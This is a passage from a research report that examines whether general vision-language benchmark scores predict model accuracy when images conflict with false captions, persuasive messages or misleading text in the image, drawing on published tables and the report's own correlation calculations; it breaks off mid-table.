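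Ren and colleagues had found a similar split in language models in *Safetywashing*. Scores on static adversarial tests, which use a fixed set of tricky questions, tracked general capability, but scores on jailbreak tests did not. This is probably because tricky questions still have right answers, and a better model finds more of them. A jailbreak test measures whether a model refuses to do something it can do, which depends more on its safety training. A fixed set of false captions resembles the static tests. If an attacker kept rewriting the caption until the model answered wrongly, the test would be more like a jailbreak, and general scores might predict the results much less well.

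### HallusionBench against MMBench and MMMU

HallusionBench contains a larger share of conflict items than MultiTrust-X, so its correlation with MMBench or MMMU would be more informative. Feizi, Rajeswar and colleagues (2025) come close to reporting this correlation in *PAIRBENCH*. They tested 23 models, from one-billion-parameter systems to GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on rating the similarity of two pictures, or of a picture and a caption, from 1 to 10. They prompted the models either to count a particular change, such as blur or rotation, as a difference or to ignore it. The main measure runs from 0, when a model's ratings carry no information about the correct ones, to 1.

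The researchers then compared this measure with the same models' scores on the OpenVLM Leaderboard. The rank correlation was 0.89 with MMMU, 0.81 with MMBench, 0.75 with HallusionBench and 0.50 with OCRBench, a test of reading text in images. The paper does not correlate these benchmarks with one another, but its figures limit what the answer can be. If test A has a correlation of r₁ with test B and r₂ with test C, the correlation between B and C must lie within

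r₁r₂ ± √[(1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)]

For HallusionBench and MMMU, this gives a correlation between 0.37 and 0.97, which means that the two benchmarks rank about 62% to 92% of model pairs in the same order. For HallusionBench and MMBench, the range is 0.22 to nearly 1. These limits were calculated for this report. Across these 23 models, then, MMMU and MMBench scores both correlated at least weakly with HallusionBench scores. If the similarity test captures everything that HallusionBench and MMMU have in common, their expected correlation is about 0.67, the middle of the range.

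Even a correlation near the top of the range would be little help in choosing between good models, because the 23 models vary widely in performance, which raises all the correlations. On the similarity test, MolmoE-1B and Chameleon-7B scored close to zero on nearly every part, while Gemini 1.5 Flash averaged about 57%.

General scores predicted consistency much less well. To measure it, Feizi and colleagues also showed each pair in reverse order and checked whether the rating stayed within one point. In one case, Gemini 1.5 Pro, told to ignore colour changes, rated the similarity between a photograph of a sandwich and a purple-tinted copy as 10 in one order and 1 in the other. Consistency had a rank correlation of 0.35 with MMMU, 0.25 with MMBench and 0.43 with HallusionBench. With 23 models, the differences between these three are too small to interpret, but all are well below the correlations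 for the main measure.

### Weaker correlations among stronger models

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks*, studied how much the parts of a benchmark overlap, using published results for more than 100 models. They ranked the models on each of MMBench's skills and calculated the correlation between every pair of rankings. The redundancy of a skill is its average correlation with all the others:

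redundancy of skill i = [1/(m − 1)] × Σ corr(Rᵢ, Rⱼ), summed over all j ≠ i

where m is the number of skills and Rᵢ is the ranking of the models on skill i. A skill with high redundancy adds little, because the other skills already put the models in much the same order.

The researchers calculated these correlations separately for the 50 models with the highest overall MMBench scores and the 50 with the lowest. Among the bottom 50, most pairs of skills had correlations above 0.6. Among the top 50, nearly all the skills were much less correlated. Recognising celebrities, which depends on knowledge more than perception, was especially weakly correlated with the other skills. The same contrast between strong and weak models appeared in AI2D, a test on diagrams, and in SEED-Bench.

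The paper's explanation is that weak models are poor at everything, so improving their basic abilities raises all their scores together. Strong models already have those basics and differ in how they handle harder tasks. This is plausible, but a narrower range of scores and more noise would also lower the correlations. Another result in the paper suggests that noise plays some part. When the researchers drew random subsets of questions from 18 benchmarks, half the questions were usually enough to reproduce the full ranking almost exactly, but ranking the top 50 models took more questions than ranking the bottom 50. If strong models are harder to rank on a whole benchmark, they must be even harder to rank on a single skill, which has fewer questions. Some MMBench skills have only about 125 questions, which gives a score of 85% a standard error of about three points.

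If noise explains the weaker correlation among the best models, longer tests would reveal a more stable order that general scores might predict well. If strong models really have different strengths, a longer general benchmark won't help, and a buyer has to test the skill in question. In both cases, an MMBench average is a weaker guide to a particular skill among the best models than among weak ones. If that holds even for skills inside MMBench, there is little reason to expect the average to order the best models correctly on conflict items, which MMBench hardly contains. The top 50 models in this study date from early 2025 or before, and today's leaders are probably closer together on tests like MMBench.

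### Factors behind the scores

Factor analysis looks for a few hidden variables that explain the correlations among many tests. If conflict tests depended on the same factor as general benchmarks, a good general score would be enough to predict them. For *What Are We Measuring When We Evaluate Large Vision-Language Models?*, Tiong, Zhao and colleagues (2024) studied four models (BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and mPLUG-Owl) instead of comparing many different ones, as is more usual. They trained a separate copy of each model on each of 23 tasks, then tested every copy and the four originals on 29 tasks, which produced 2,784 scores. The idea is that two tests need the same skill if the same kinds of training help with both.

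One general factor dominated. After the researchers removed its influence statistically, six smaller factors remained. Two reflected the difference between free answers and multiple choice, two separated reading text in images from reasoning, and two concerned describing pictures and spatial relations. Answer length also had a surprisingly strong effect, since training helped most on tests with answers of similar length. Format therefore mattered here, as it seems to have in the scores from Shi and colleagues.

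None of the 29 tests is designed specifically to measure performance when image and text conflict. The closest is MORE, in which a model explains why a caption is sarcastic, since sarcastic captions often clash with their pictures. MORE fell on the same side as tasks that need outside knowledge and context, and opposite tasks that mainly involve reading words and numbers off an image. This hints that reading text well and noticing that it doesn't fit the picture are different skills. But MORE is only one task, and all four models did badly on it.

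The factors also changed with the strength of the model. Tiong and colleagues derived them from three models and checked how well they described the fourth. The error was small for MiniGPT-4 (14.2) and mPLUG-Owl (16.3) but large for BLIP-2 (85.6), which had by far the highest average score before the extra training. For LLaVA, the error was 63.0 with BLIP-2 among the three and 25.2 without it. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but the result fits the MMBench finding that patterns among weak models may not hold for stronger ones.

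In *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2025) took the factors for their benchmark, VisFactor, from psychology. They adapted 20 tests from a 1976 battery for people, including mental rotation, paper folding and finding a shape hidden in a pattern. GPT-5.5 scored highest of the 39 models in the current version, at 55.9%, while university students averaged 78.8%. The researchers also compared VisFactor with 13 existing vision benchmarks and concluded that it had good construct validity.

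The paper suggests that progress on general benchmarks may not reflect mastery of visual skills. However, a large gap between a model's scores on two benchmarks doesn't show that the benchmarks rank models differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored nearly 90% on MMBench and 17.4% on VisFactor, but a technical fault may explain part of the gap. It scored 3.1%, 0% and 0% on the three visual memory tests, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 25%, 8.3% and 41.7%.

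VisFactor's internal consistency, measured by Cronbach's alpha, is 0.94. That sounds as if the 20 tests all measure one thing, but alpha rises with the number of tests. For k tests with an average correlation of r̄ between them, and scores on a common scale,

alpha = k·r̄ / [1 + (k − 1)·r̄]

With 20 tests, an average correlation of only 0.44 between them gives an alpha of 0.94. A total score, such as a general benchmark's average, can therefore be very reliable and still predict any one of its parts only moderately well.

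One experiment with VisFactor suggests why skill with ordinary pictures might not carry over to counterfactual images. Models had to remember which number went with which picture. With 80 pairs of recognisable pictures, GPT-4.1 got 92.86% right and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 85.71%. With abstract line patterns, their scores fell to 33.33% and 9.52%. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models rely on names, such as "chair" or "fish", more than on the visual pattern. A model that reduced a photograph of a five-legged dog to "dog" could easily lose the fifth leg, although VisFactor does not test this.

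### Predicting scores that nobody has measured

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Predict Performance of Large Models across Vision-Language Tasks?*, tried to infer some benchmark scores from others to reduce testing time. They estimated that testing a 7-billion-parameter model on 50 benchmarks takes about 20 hours on one high-end processor. They collected the results of 108 models on 176 datasets from 36 benchmarks, hid some of the results and tried to predict them from the rest.

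Their method, probabilistic matrix factorisation, also serves to recommend films from other users' ratings. It gives each model and each dataset a short list of numbers and predicts a score by multiplying the two lists term by term and adding up:

predicted score = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_D·v_D

where the u's belong to the model, the v's belong to the dataset and D is the length of the lists. If D were 1, every dataset would rank the models in the same order, or in exactly the reverse order, and one general score would be all anyone needed. Longer lists allow a model to be strong on one group of datasets and weak on another.

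The method beat simpler ones when more than 10% of the scores were known. With fewer, the basic version could do worse than predicting the average, although adding facts about the models, such as their size and visual encoder, helped. A good prediction therefore needs several scores for both the model and the dataset, though not a score on every benchmark. A new conflict test has no scores at first, so someone has to run it on a fair number of models before anyone can predict the rest.

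The 176 datasets include hallucination tests, but the method can be accurate overall and still make large errors on a few datasets. It also estimates the uncertainty for each missing score. When Zhao and colleagues measured the most uncertain scores first, the remaining errors shrank much faster than when they chose scores at random. A buyer could use the same approach to decide whether to run a conflict test. The test adds little if the model's other scores already predict the result closely, but a general average can't replace it if the uncertainty is large.

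### Common causes and mixed tests

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the correlation of 0.69 that stronger capabilities contribute to reliable behaviour without fully determining it. The data also fit other explanations. OpenAI and Anthropic could afford both large models and extensive safety training, so their models would score high on both measures even if neither affected the other. Trustworthiness can also rise without a larger model, since safety training and a more robust visual encoder raised LLaVA-1.5-7B from 48.45 to 69.66 on the MultiTrust-X scale. A correlation across finished models can't show how raising one model's MMMU score would affect its accuracy when image and text conflict.

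Mixing different kinds of questions in one benchmark can also distort its correlations with others. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues compared 37 models on four mathematics benchmarks and found that MathVista correlated least with the other three. Between 30% and 40% of its questions were not really mathematical, and some were only about the contents of a picture. When the researchers removed the general questions, MathVista's correlations with the other benchmarks rose significantly. HallusionBench may have the opposite problem, because more than half of its questions involve no edited image, and these may account for its correlation with general benchmarks.

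A test that mixes ordinary and conflict questions can rank models in the same order as a general benchmark even when the lower-ranked model handles conflict better. Suppose a test has 60 ordinary questions and 40 conflict questions. Model P gets 80% of the ordinary questions and 40% of the conflict questions right, for a total of 64. Model Q gets 70% and 50%, for a total of 62. P would also rank first on a general benchmark, although Q is better when image and text conflict. Separate scores for the conflict questions would reveal this. They still wouldn't show how much of each model's failure the conflict caused, because the conflict questions may be harder for other reasons. To measure that, experimenters have to give each model the same questions with and without the conflict.

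## Experiments that put false text beside the image

In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave ten models the same questions with and without a false description of the picture. One question asks which green vegetable is on a pizza. The answer is pepper, but the false description mentions broccoli.

The 5,500 questions cover four tasks. VQAv2 (everyday photographs), DocVQA (scanned documents) and MathVista (mathematical problems with images) supply 1,000 each. The other 2,500 ask which brand a web page belongs to, as part of detecting phishing. For each question in the first three tasks, GPT-4o wrote a true and a false description with similar sentence structure. For the web pages, the researchers inserted an invented brand name into the page's code. They also tested every question with an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. Before the text, they included a sentence warning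 the models that the text might contain errors.

The false descriptions were suitably misleading. When GPT-4o answered the VQAv2 questions from the text alone, it got 90.07% right with the true descriptions and 17.59% with the false ones.

### Ten models on everyday photographs

The table lists the VQAv2 results in order of clean accuracy.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Conflict accuracy | Clean rank | Conflict rank | Retention | Text preference ratio |
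|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.51 | 50.79 | 1 | 4 | 59% | 29% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 82.96 | 42.87 | 2 | 6 | 52% | 68% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 81.02 | 37.61 | 3 | 7 | 46% | 74% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.45 | 28.69 | 4 | 9 | 36% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 78.39 | 70.75 | 5 | 1 | 90% | 27% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 76.33 | 49.29 | 6 | 5 | 65% | 59% |
| Phi3.5 | 75.65 | 35.23 | 7 | 8 | 47% | 74% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.82 | 51.55 | 8 | 3 | 74% | 52% |
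| Claude Sonnet | 66.88 | 68.17 | 9 | 2 | 102% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku | 50.08 | 25.54 | 10 | 10 | 51% | 83% |

LLaVA-NeXT-34B has the second-highest accuracy on the clean questions but loses almost half of it when the description is false. Claude Sonnet has the second-lowest accuracy on the clean questions, but its accuracy rises slightly with false descriptions and is the second-highest there.

The squared differences between the two ranks add up to 158, so the rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 158)/990, or about 0.04. Clean accuracy puts 24 of the 45 pairs of models in the right order, hardly better than a coin toss. Deng and colleagues do not report rank correlations, but their published accuracies are enough to calculate them, for this task and the others:

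| Task | Clean accuracy with conflict accuracy | Pairs in the same order | Clean accuracy with retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 0.04 | 53% | −0.31 |
| DocVQA | 0.93 | 91% | 0.88 |
| MathVista | 0.87 | 84% | 0.22 |

On DocVQA, the models with the highest clean accuracy also kept the largest share of it when the text conflicted with the image, so their higher starting points don't fully explain the high correlation between clean and conflict accuracy. Claude Sonnet fell only from 87.0% to 84.6%, while LLaVA-NeXT-7B fell from 53.6% to 10.0%. On MathVista, clean accuracy predicts conflict accuracy almost as well but is a poor predictor of the share kept, so differences in starting accuracy could explain most of the 0.87 correlation.

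For brand recognition, the correlation between clean and conflict accuracy is 0.78. The paper's appendix has different conflict scores for two of the LLaVA models, which would lower the correlation to 0.75. The main exception is Molmo-7B-D, whose accuracy dropped from 87.44% to 41.44% when the page's code contained the invented brand.

With only ten models, the 95% intervals are wide, about −0.60 to 0.65 for VQAv2 and 0.64 to 0.99 for DocVQA. But both results come from the same ten models, and they differ enough to need an explanation.

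### Why VQAv2 gives a different result

Much of the difference comes from the gap between open and proprietary models. On VQAv2, the six open models average 80% on clean items and 41% with false descriptions, while the four proprietary models average 66% and 54%. Within each group, models with higher clean accuracy tend to have higher conflict accuracy. The rank correlation is 0.54 for the open models and 0.80 for the proprietary ones, though this is weak evidence because the groups are so small. Combining the groups hides the relation because the open models have higher clean scores and lower conflict scores on average.

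One possible reason is that some open models were trained on VQAv2 questions, which would raise their clean scores without making them better at resisting false text. LLaVA-NeXT-7B slightly outscores GPT-4o on VQAv2 (79.45% to 78.39%), but GPT-4o is far ahead on DocVQA (85.0% to 53.6%) and MathVista (58.9% to 35.8%). One would expect this pattern if LLaVA-NeXT had been trained on VQAv2, but Deng and colleagues don't say which models were, so this remains a hypothesis.

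The scoring method may also affect the results. VQAv2's standard method compares a model's answer with short answers from people, so a correct but wordy answer can lose credit. Deng and colleagues asked for a single word or phrase to reduce this problem, but they probably didn't remove it. Claude Sonnet's accuracy rose from 66.88% to 70.89% when they added an irrelevant Wikipedia passage. The gain more likely came from a change in how Sonnet phrased its answers, or from the warning that came with the text, than from the passage's content. Sonnet's retention of 102% is therefore probably too high. Measured against its score with irrelevant text, its retention was about 96%.

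If wordiness lowered each proprietary model's score by just 10 points on both the clean and the conflict items, correcting for it would raise the rank correlation from 0.04 to 0.52. The two Claude models alone don't explain the low correlation, which is −0.12 without them.

Both explanations imply that clean VQAv2 scores are a poor measure of how good these models are. If so, clean scores from another test should predict the VQAv2 conflict scores better, and they do: the rank correlation with conflict accuracy on VQAv2 is 0.66 for clean DocVQA accuracy and 0.81 for clean MathVista accuracy. MathVista accuracy also has a correlation of −0.85 with the text preference ratio on VQAv2, so models that were better at visual mathematics tended to follow false descriptions of photographs less often.

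Across all ten models, the correlation between MathVista accuracy and conflict accuracy on VQAv2 is 0.81, with an interval of about 0.26 to 0.96. This is some of the best evidence that a general score can predict resistance to false text, and it avoids the arithmetic problem because the two scores come from different questions. The gap between open and proprietary models may account for part of the correlation, since three of the top four models on MathVista are proprietary. Among the six open models, the correlation is 0.60.

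The order and wording of the prompt also matter. Phi3.5 followed the text more often when the text came before the image than after it. Asking LLaVA-NeXT-7B to focus on the image raised its conflict accuracy on VQAv2 from 28.69% to 34.27%. The size of the language model made a larger difference. The text preference ratio was 86% for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-NeXT and 68% for the 34-billion-parameter version. Qwen2-VL-7B, however, had a ratio of 29% with only 7 billion parameters. Its conflict accuracy still fell by 35 points, because many of its answers matched neither the answer it gave from the image alone nor the one it gave from the text alone. The researchers counted only exact matches, so some of these may be the text's answer in different words.

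### Persuasion after a correct answer

In *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) removed the arithmetic link. They gave 11 models 2,000 questions from A-OKVQA, a test that combines photographs with general knowledge, and kept the 920 that every model answered correctly. Every model's clean accuracy on these questions was therefore 100%, so any later difference between the models came from the false text.

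The researchers then argued for a wrong answer in up to four rounds of conversation. In one example, the highest bird in the picture is flying, but the messages claim it is sitting. They tested four styles separately: plain repetition, a seemingly logical argument, a claim to expertise, and an emotional appeal. Once a model gave in on a question, the answer stayed wrong, so scores could not rise from round to round. Average accuracy was 51.7% after the first round.

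| Model | Accuracy on all 2,000 questions | Accuracy after four rounds, from 100% |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 91.8 | 50.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.3 | 79.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 89.1 | 36.4 |
| InternVL3-2B | 88.7 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 88.3 | 56.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.9 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 86.7 | 18.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 66.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 79.3 | 35.3 |
| InternVL3-1B | 75.6 | 25.9 |
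| GPT-4o mini | 73.9 | 12.0 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that strong initial ability does not necessarily bring robustness. Their figures support this, but ability and robustness are still related. The rank correlation between them is about 0.61, with a wide interval from about −0.05 to 0.90, and 73% of pairs of models are in the same order on both measures. Within the InternVL3 family, each larger model was more accurate and harder to persuade.

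The first eight rows matter more to a buyer. These models are within 5.4 points of each other on the ordinary questions, but their accuracy after persuasion ranges from 18.3% to 79.4%. The rank correlation between the two scores is only 0.26 among these models. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o are half a point apart on ordinary questions and more than 44 points apart after persuasion.

The style of the false text also changes how the models rank. After one round of repetition, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right 81.8% of the time and GPT-4o 26.4%. After a logical argument, GPT-4o was right 79.6% of the time and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 42.6%. Accuracy on the original 2,000 questions has a rank correlation of 0.79 with first-round accuracy under repetition, but 0.41 with first-round accuracy under logical argument. A developer who reports that a model resists one style of false text has therefore shown little about how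 it handles the others.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most robust model, but it also wrote the persuasive messages, and a model may be less easily swayed by arguments in its own style. The researchers also turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which people often leave on, so the ranking may not hold in ordinary use. A short instruction to check the image carefully helped all four proprietary models but didn't change their order. It raised average accuracy after one round from 16.3% to 22.9% for GPT-4o mini and from 69.9% to 74.6% for GPT-4o.

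### Multiple choice and open answers

MMBench and most of MMMU are multiple-choice, but people who use a model at work rarely give it answer choices. *V-FAT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models with and without answer choices, on 4,026 items at three levels. Level 1 shows an unusual picture with a neutral question. Level 2, the only level that tests false text alone, shows an ordinary picture with a misleading prompt. Level 3 combines an unusual picture with a prompt that supports the model's prior.

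In the multiple-choice format, the options include what the picture shows and what the prompt claims. In the open format, the model writes a short answer, and another language model judges whether the answer is correct. The table gives accuracy for seven of the 12 models.

| Model | Level 2, multiple choice | Level 2, open answers | All levels, multiple choice | All levels, open answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
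| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 85.43 | 55.96 | 82.78 | 64.24 |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.11 | 78.48 | 79.25 | 70.86 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.81 | 71.19 | 88.74 | 76.38 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 74.17 | 40.40 | 75.72 | 55.63 |
| InternVL3-78B | 71.52 | 65.23 | 68.10 | 60.93 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59.60 | 64.57 | 60.26 | 58.61 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46.36 | 60.93 | 46.91 | 55.08 |

Across all three levels, the rankings of the 12 models in the two formats have a correlation of about 0.69. On Level 2 alone, the correlation is −0.04, so how well a model resists a misleading prompt in multiple-choice questions does not predict how well it resists one when answering in its own words. No general score could predict both Level 2 rankings well.

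Across all levels, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores higher than InternVL3-78B in multiple choice (75.72% to 68.10%) but lower in open answers (55.63% to 60.93%). Wang and colleagues don't report MMMU scores for the two, but whichever model scores higher on MMMU does worse than the other in one of these formats.

The split probably arises because multiple-choice options include the true answer, while in the open format the model has to reject the user's claim without seeing that answer. This would explain why the Qwen models do much worse on open answers at Level 2, but not why Gemma 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 do better. Chance explains only a small part of these gaps. Nearly all the published percentages correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 302. If each Level 2 score is based on 302 questions, its standard error is between two and three points.

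Larger models in the Qwen2.5-VL family did better in both formats. The "thinking" version of Qwen3-VL-8B, which reasons before answering, averaged 74.72% in multiple choice and 57.28% in open answers, below the standard version's 77.15% and 60.15%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model may use the extra steps to argue for what the prompt claims. This comparison covers only one small model, so it doesn't show whether reasoning helps larger ones.

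V-FAT also has its own score, which combines accuracy with resistance, the share of items on which the model avoids the false answer:

visual robustness score = 2 × accuracy × resistance / (accuracy + resistance)

A model that is right 60% of the time and follows the text 30% of the time has a resistance of 70% and a score of 0.65. If it followed the text only 10% of the time, with the same accuracy, the score would be 0.72. A model therefore scores higher when more of its errors are unrelated to the text, which may be useful for diagnosis but is of little use to a buyer. V-FAT also lacks clean versions of its Level 2 items, so nobody can calculate retention from it.

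### Questions that do not fit the picture

Sometimes the text is a question that makes no sense for the picture. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, built such a test from MMBench. They kept only questions that need the image and made them unsolvable by removing the right option, replacing all the options with unrelated ones, or pairing the question with a different image. Only the last method creates a mismatch between image and text, and it accounts for 356 of the 2,095 questions. A model gets credit if it declines to answer or says that the image is irrelevant.

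These figures are for four models without any hint that a question might be unsolvable:

| Model | Accuracy with the right image | Accuracy with a mismatched image |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 85.4 | 3.1 |
| InternVL2-8B | 82.3 | 35.1 |
| GPT-4o | 73.6 | 90.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 67.4 | 44.9 |

LLaVA-OneVision scores highest of the four on ordinary questions but almost never detects that the picture is the wrong one. Across all 22 models, Miyai and colleagues report correlations of 0.07 to 0.39 between original MMBench accuracy and accuracy on the three kinds of unsolvable question. By the formula for pairs, ranking models by their original accuracy would put 52% to 63% of pairs in the right order for accuracy on the unsolvable versions. Both accuracies use MMBench questions and the CircularEval scoring rule, so a difference in subject matter or format can't explain the weak correlations.

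Models' tendency to decline questions probably explains more of it. Miyai and colleagues note that proprietary models are trained to refuse requests, while open models often compete on public benchmarks, where every question has an answer. When the researchers gave LLaVA-OneVision the correct answer in words and asked it to choose "None of the above" if no option fitted, it usually failed, so its weakness was partly in the language model. GPT-4o passed this check in most categories, so its remaining difficulty was in understanding the image.

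A hint in the prompt strengthens the link with MMBench. The paper's main measure is dual accuracy, which requires a model to answer the ordinary question and also recognise the unsolvable one. For mismatched images, its rank correlation with original MMBench accuracy, calculated from the published scores, is 0.07 without a hint. It rises to 0.48 when the prompt tells the models to say so if the image is irrelevant. Dual accuracy can't be higher than accuracy on the ordinary questions, which explains part of the 0.48. But some models clearly can detect a mismatch and don't mention it unless asked. CogVLM2 went from 0% to 42.7% with the instruction.

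A question can also contain a smaller error, such as asking for the colour of a ball when the picture shows only a surfing dog. *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents MMMC, a dataset of 20,000 such questions, including 2,000 for testing. The errors concern objects, their attributes or the relations between them. The paper counts an answer as a hallucination if it accepts the false assumption.

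All six models hallucinated on more than 40% of the test questions. With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, the rates before any extra training were:

| Model | Hallucination rate | Quality of answers (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 46.55% | 2.07 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 52.35% | 2.25 |
| GPT-4o | 59.40% | 2.12 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 69.65% | 1.92 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 82.10% | 1.81 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 93.25% | 1.73 |

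The smallest model hallucinated least, and GPT-4o hallucinated more than both Qwen models. But the larger Qwen model scored higher than the smaller one on the quality scale, which also covers relevance and fluency. An irrelevant answer can avoid the false assumption and still be useless, so a model can have a low hallucination rate without being accurate.

The ranking of the two Qwen models also depends on the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues asked the models to check first whether the image contained what the question mentioned, the rate fell to 40.10% for Qwen2-VL-7B and rose to 62.10% for Qwen2-VL-2B. GPT-4o hardly changed. The larger Qwen model may be better at following the instruction, which would make a general score more useful when the prompt asks for a check.

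### Noticing the contradiction

In document checking, the best response to a conflict is often to report it. *CLASH* (Popordanoska, Li and Blaschko, 2025) tests whether models do this, using 1,289 photographs, each with a caption that is wrong about one object or attribute. For example, a snowboarder might be described as a skier. Each question asks about the wrong detail. The options are the image's answer, the caption's answer, an unrelated answer and "Conflicting information – cannot answer", which is correct. The prompt tells the models to choose that last option if the image and caption contradict each other.

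Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 88.48% of the time and GPT-5 86.78%. Most of the others rarely did:

| Model | Reported the conflict | Followed the image | Followed the caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.48% | 2.87% | 7.97% |
| GPT-5 | 86.78% | 1.09% | 10.71% |
| InstructBLIP-T5-xxl | 63.87% | 12.72% | 19.99% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 13.56% | 69.57% | 12.26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 7.51% | 74.98% | 15.57% |
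| Qwen3-VL-8B | 7.13% | 76.95% | 14.19% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 3.81% | 81.45% | 12.83% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 0.13% | 32.28% | 44.68% |

Scoring the models on whether they answer from the image would nearly reverse the ranking in this table. Qwen3-VL-30B would come first with 81% and GPT-5 last with 1%, although GPT-5 was doing what the prompt asked. The Qwen model usually gives the right answer about the picture but doesn't mention that the caption disagrees. So a general benchmark could predict how well models answer from the image or how well they report the conflict, but not both.

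For seven older open models, Popordanoska and colleagues also report accuracy with the original, correct captions. The rank correlation between this accuracy and conflict detection is about −0.43, calculated from their results with relaxed answer matching. The negative sign means little because five of the seven models detected fewer than 3% of the conflicts, so their order is mostly chance. InstructBLIP detected the most conflicts (63.59%) but had the lowest accuracy with correct captions (42.70%), possibly because it chooses the conflict option too readily.

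The same comparison shows how much strict scoring can distort clean accuracy. Phi3-Vision scored 48.77% with correct captions when only a bracketed letter counted as an answer, and 89.45% when the researchers also accepted other forms. LLaVA-v1.5-7B went from 63.84% to 90.44%. These errors are several times larger than the 10-point penalty that would raise the VQAv2 correlation to 0.52. Faulty scoring could therefore realistically explain that result, although it affected different models here.

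The answer format also affects detection. When the models had to write their own answers, GPT-4.1 Mini reported 39.93% of the conflicts, almost three times its multiple-choice rate. GPT-5's rate fell to 81.16%, mainly because it left more answers empty. An insurer who wants a model to flag mismatches between claim forms and odometer photographs should therefore test it on that task, with the prompt and answer format the staff will use.

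## Experiments that put false text inside the image

A model has to read a sign or handwritten note in a photograph before the words can mislead it, whereas a caption or a user's remark reaches it as typed text. General benchmarks reward reading text in images, most directly through MMMU-Pro's screenshot questions. A model that couldn't read would do badly on these questions, but a note saying "3 apples" wouldn't change how it counted the apples in a photograph. Better reading might therefore raise a model's general score and also make the model easier to mislead.

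A stronger model may also be better at working out that false text in an image is poor evidence about the objects shown. *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (2024), which covers four open models and pictures with misleading words added, reports that powerful models were less easily distracted, though still vulnerable. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 15 recent models in *Reading ≠ Seeing* and describe their reading of text in images as near-perfect. If reading skill has levelled off among the leading models, their differences in resistance to false text must come mostly from something else.

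### Guessing a photograph's location

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SIGNPOST-BENCH*, asked 20 models for the coordinates of street views and other photographs. Buildings, plants and road layout suggest a location, and so do signs and shop names. The researchers edited the text in 5,111 scenes so that the two kinds of clue would sometimes disagree. Each scene has five versions:

| Version | Text in the scene | Average score |
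|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | 47.1 |
| Compatible | New text that fits the region or language | 44.4 |
| Removed | Selected text erased | 37.7 |
| Unrelated | Text in a different language or script, with no particular place in mind | 30.7 |
| Conflicting | The name of a real place on another continent | 29.9 |

The score for an answer d kilometres from the true location is 100 × e^(−0.005d). An exact answer gets 100, an answer 138 km off gets 50, and an answer 1,000 km off gets less than 1. The median error rose from 282 km on the original versions to 1,347 km on the conflicting versions, and the share of answers more than 2,500 km off rose from 11.7% to 31.7%.

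Some of this damage comes from removing the true text rather than adding false text. Erasing the text lowered scores by 9.4 points on average, more than half of the 17.2-point drop from the original to the conflicting version. The false place names account for the other 7.8. Unrelated text lowered scores nearly as much as conflicting text, perhaps because it isn't neutral. A shop sign in a foreign script suggests another country even if it names no place.

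For about a third of the scenes, the researchers could map the false place and check whether the answers moved there. The share of answers within 50 km of it ranged from 6.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 20.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash located one photograph to within 2 km without the false text, but was off by 9,575 km when the text welcomed visitors to the port of Marseille. Ten models in all placed that scene within 50 km of Marseille.

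Differences between scenes give the reading-skill argument some support. Models had their highest average score (59.65) in scenes where the original text named something specific, such as a street or district, and conflicting text reduced that score by 42.2%. The reduction was 25.0% in scenes where the text could appear almost anywhere, such as a global brand name.

Models that gain more from genuine text do not tend to lose more to false text. The points a model gains from genuine text (original minus removed) have a rank correlation of only 0.05 with the points it loses to false text (removed minus conflicting). Gemini 3 Flash gained the most from genuine text, 14.7 points, but lost only 5.4 to false text. This counts against reliance on text as the main weakness, because in that case the models that gain most from genuine text should also lose most to false text.

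### A correlation of 0.96 and a correlation of 0.67

Li and colleagues also give each model two summary scores. Capability is the average of its scores on the original and text-removed photographs. Robustness compares the model with its own score on the text-removed photographs:

robustness = 0.22 × retention with unrelated text + 0.44 × retention with conflicting text + 0.17 × error term + 0.17 × false-place term

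The error term is higher when conflicting text adds fewer kilometres to the model's error, and the false-place term is higher when fewer answers are near the false place. For Qwen3-VL-30B, the formula gives 0.22 × 0.864 + 0.44 × 0.849 + 0.17 × 0.633 + 0.17 × 0.761, or about 0.80. A model that ignores its input can get a nearly perfect score, as it can on retention.

In this table, the clean score is for the original photographs and the conflict score is for those with conflicting text.

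| Model | Clean score | Conflict score | Capability rank | Robustness rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64.01 | 44.41 | 1 | 3 |
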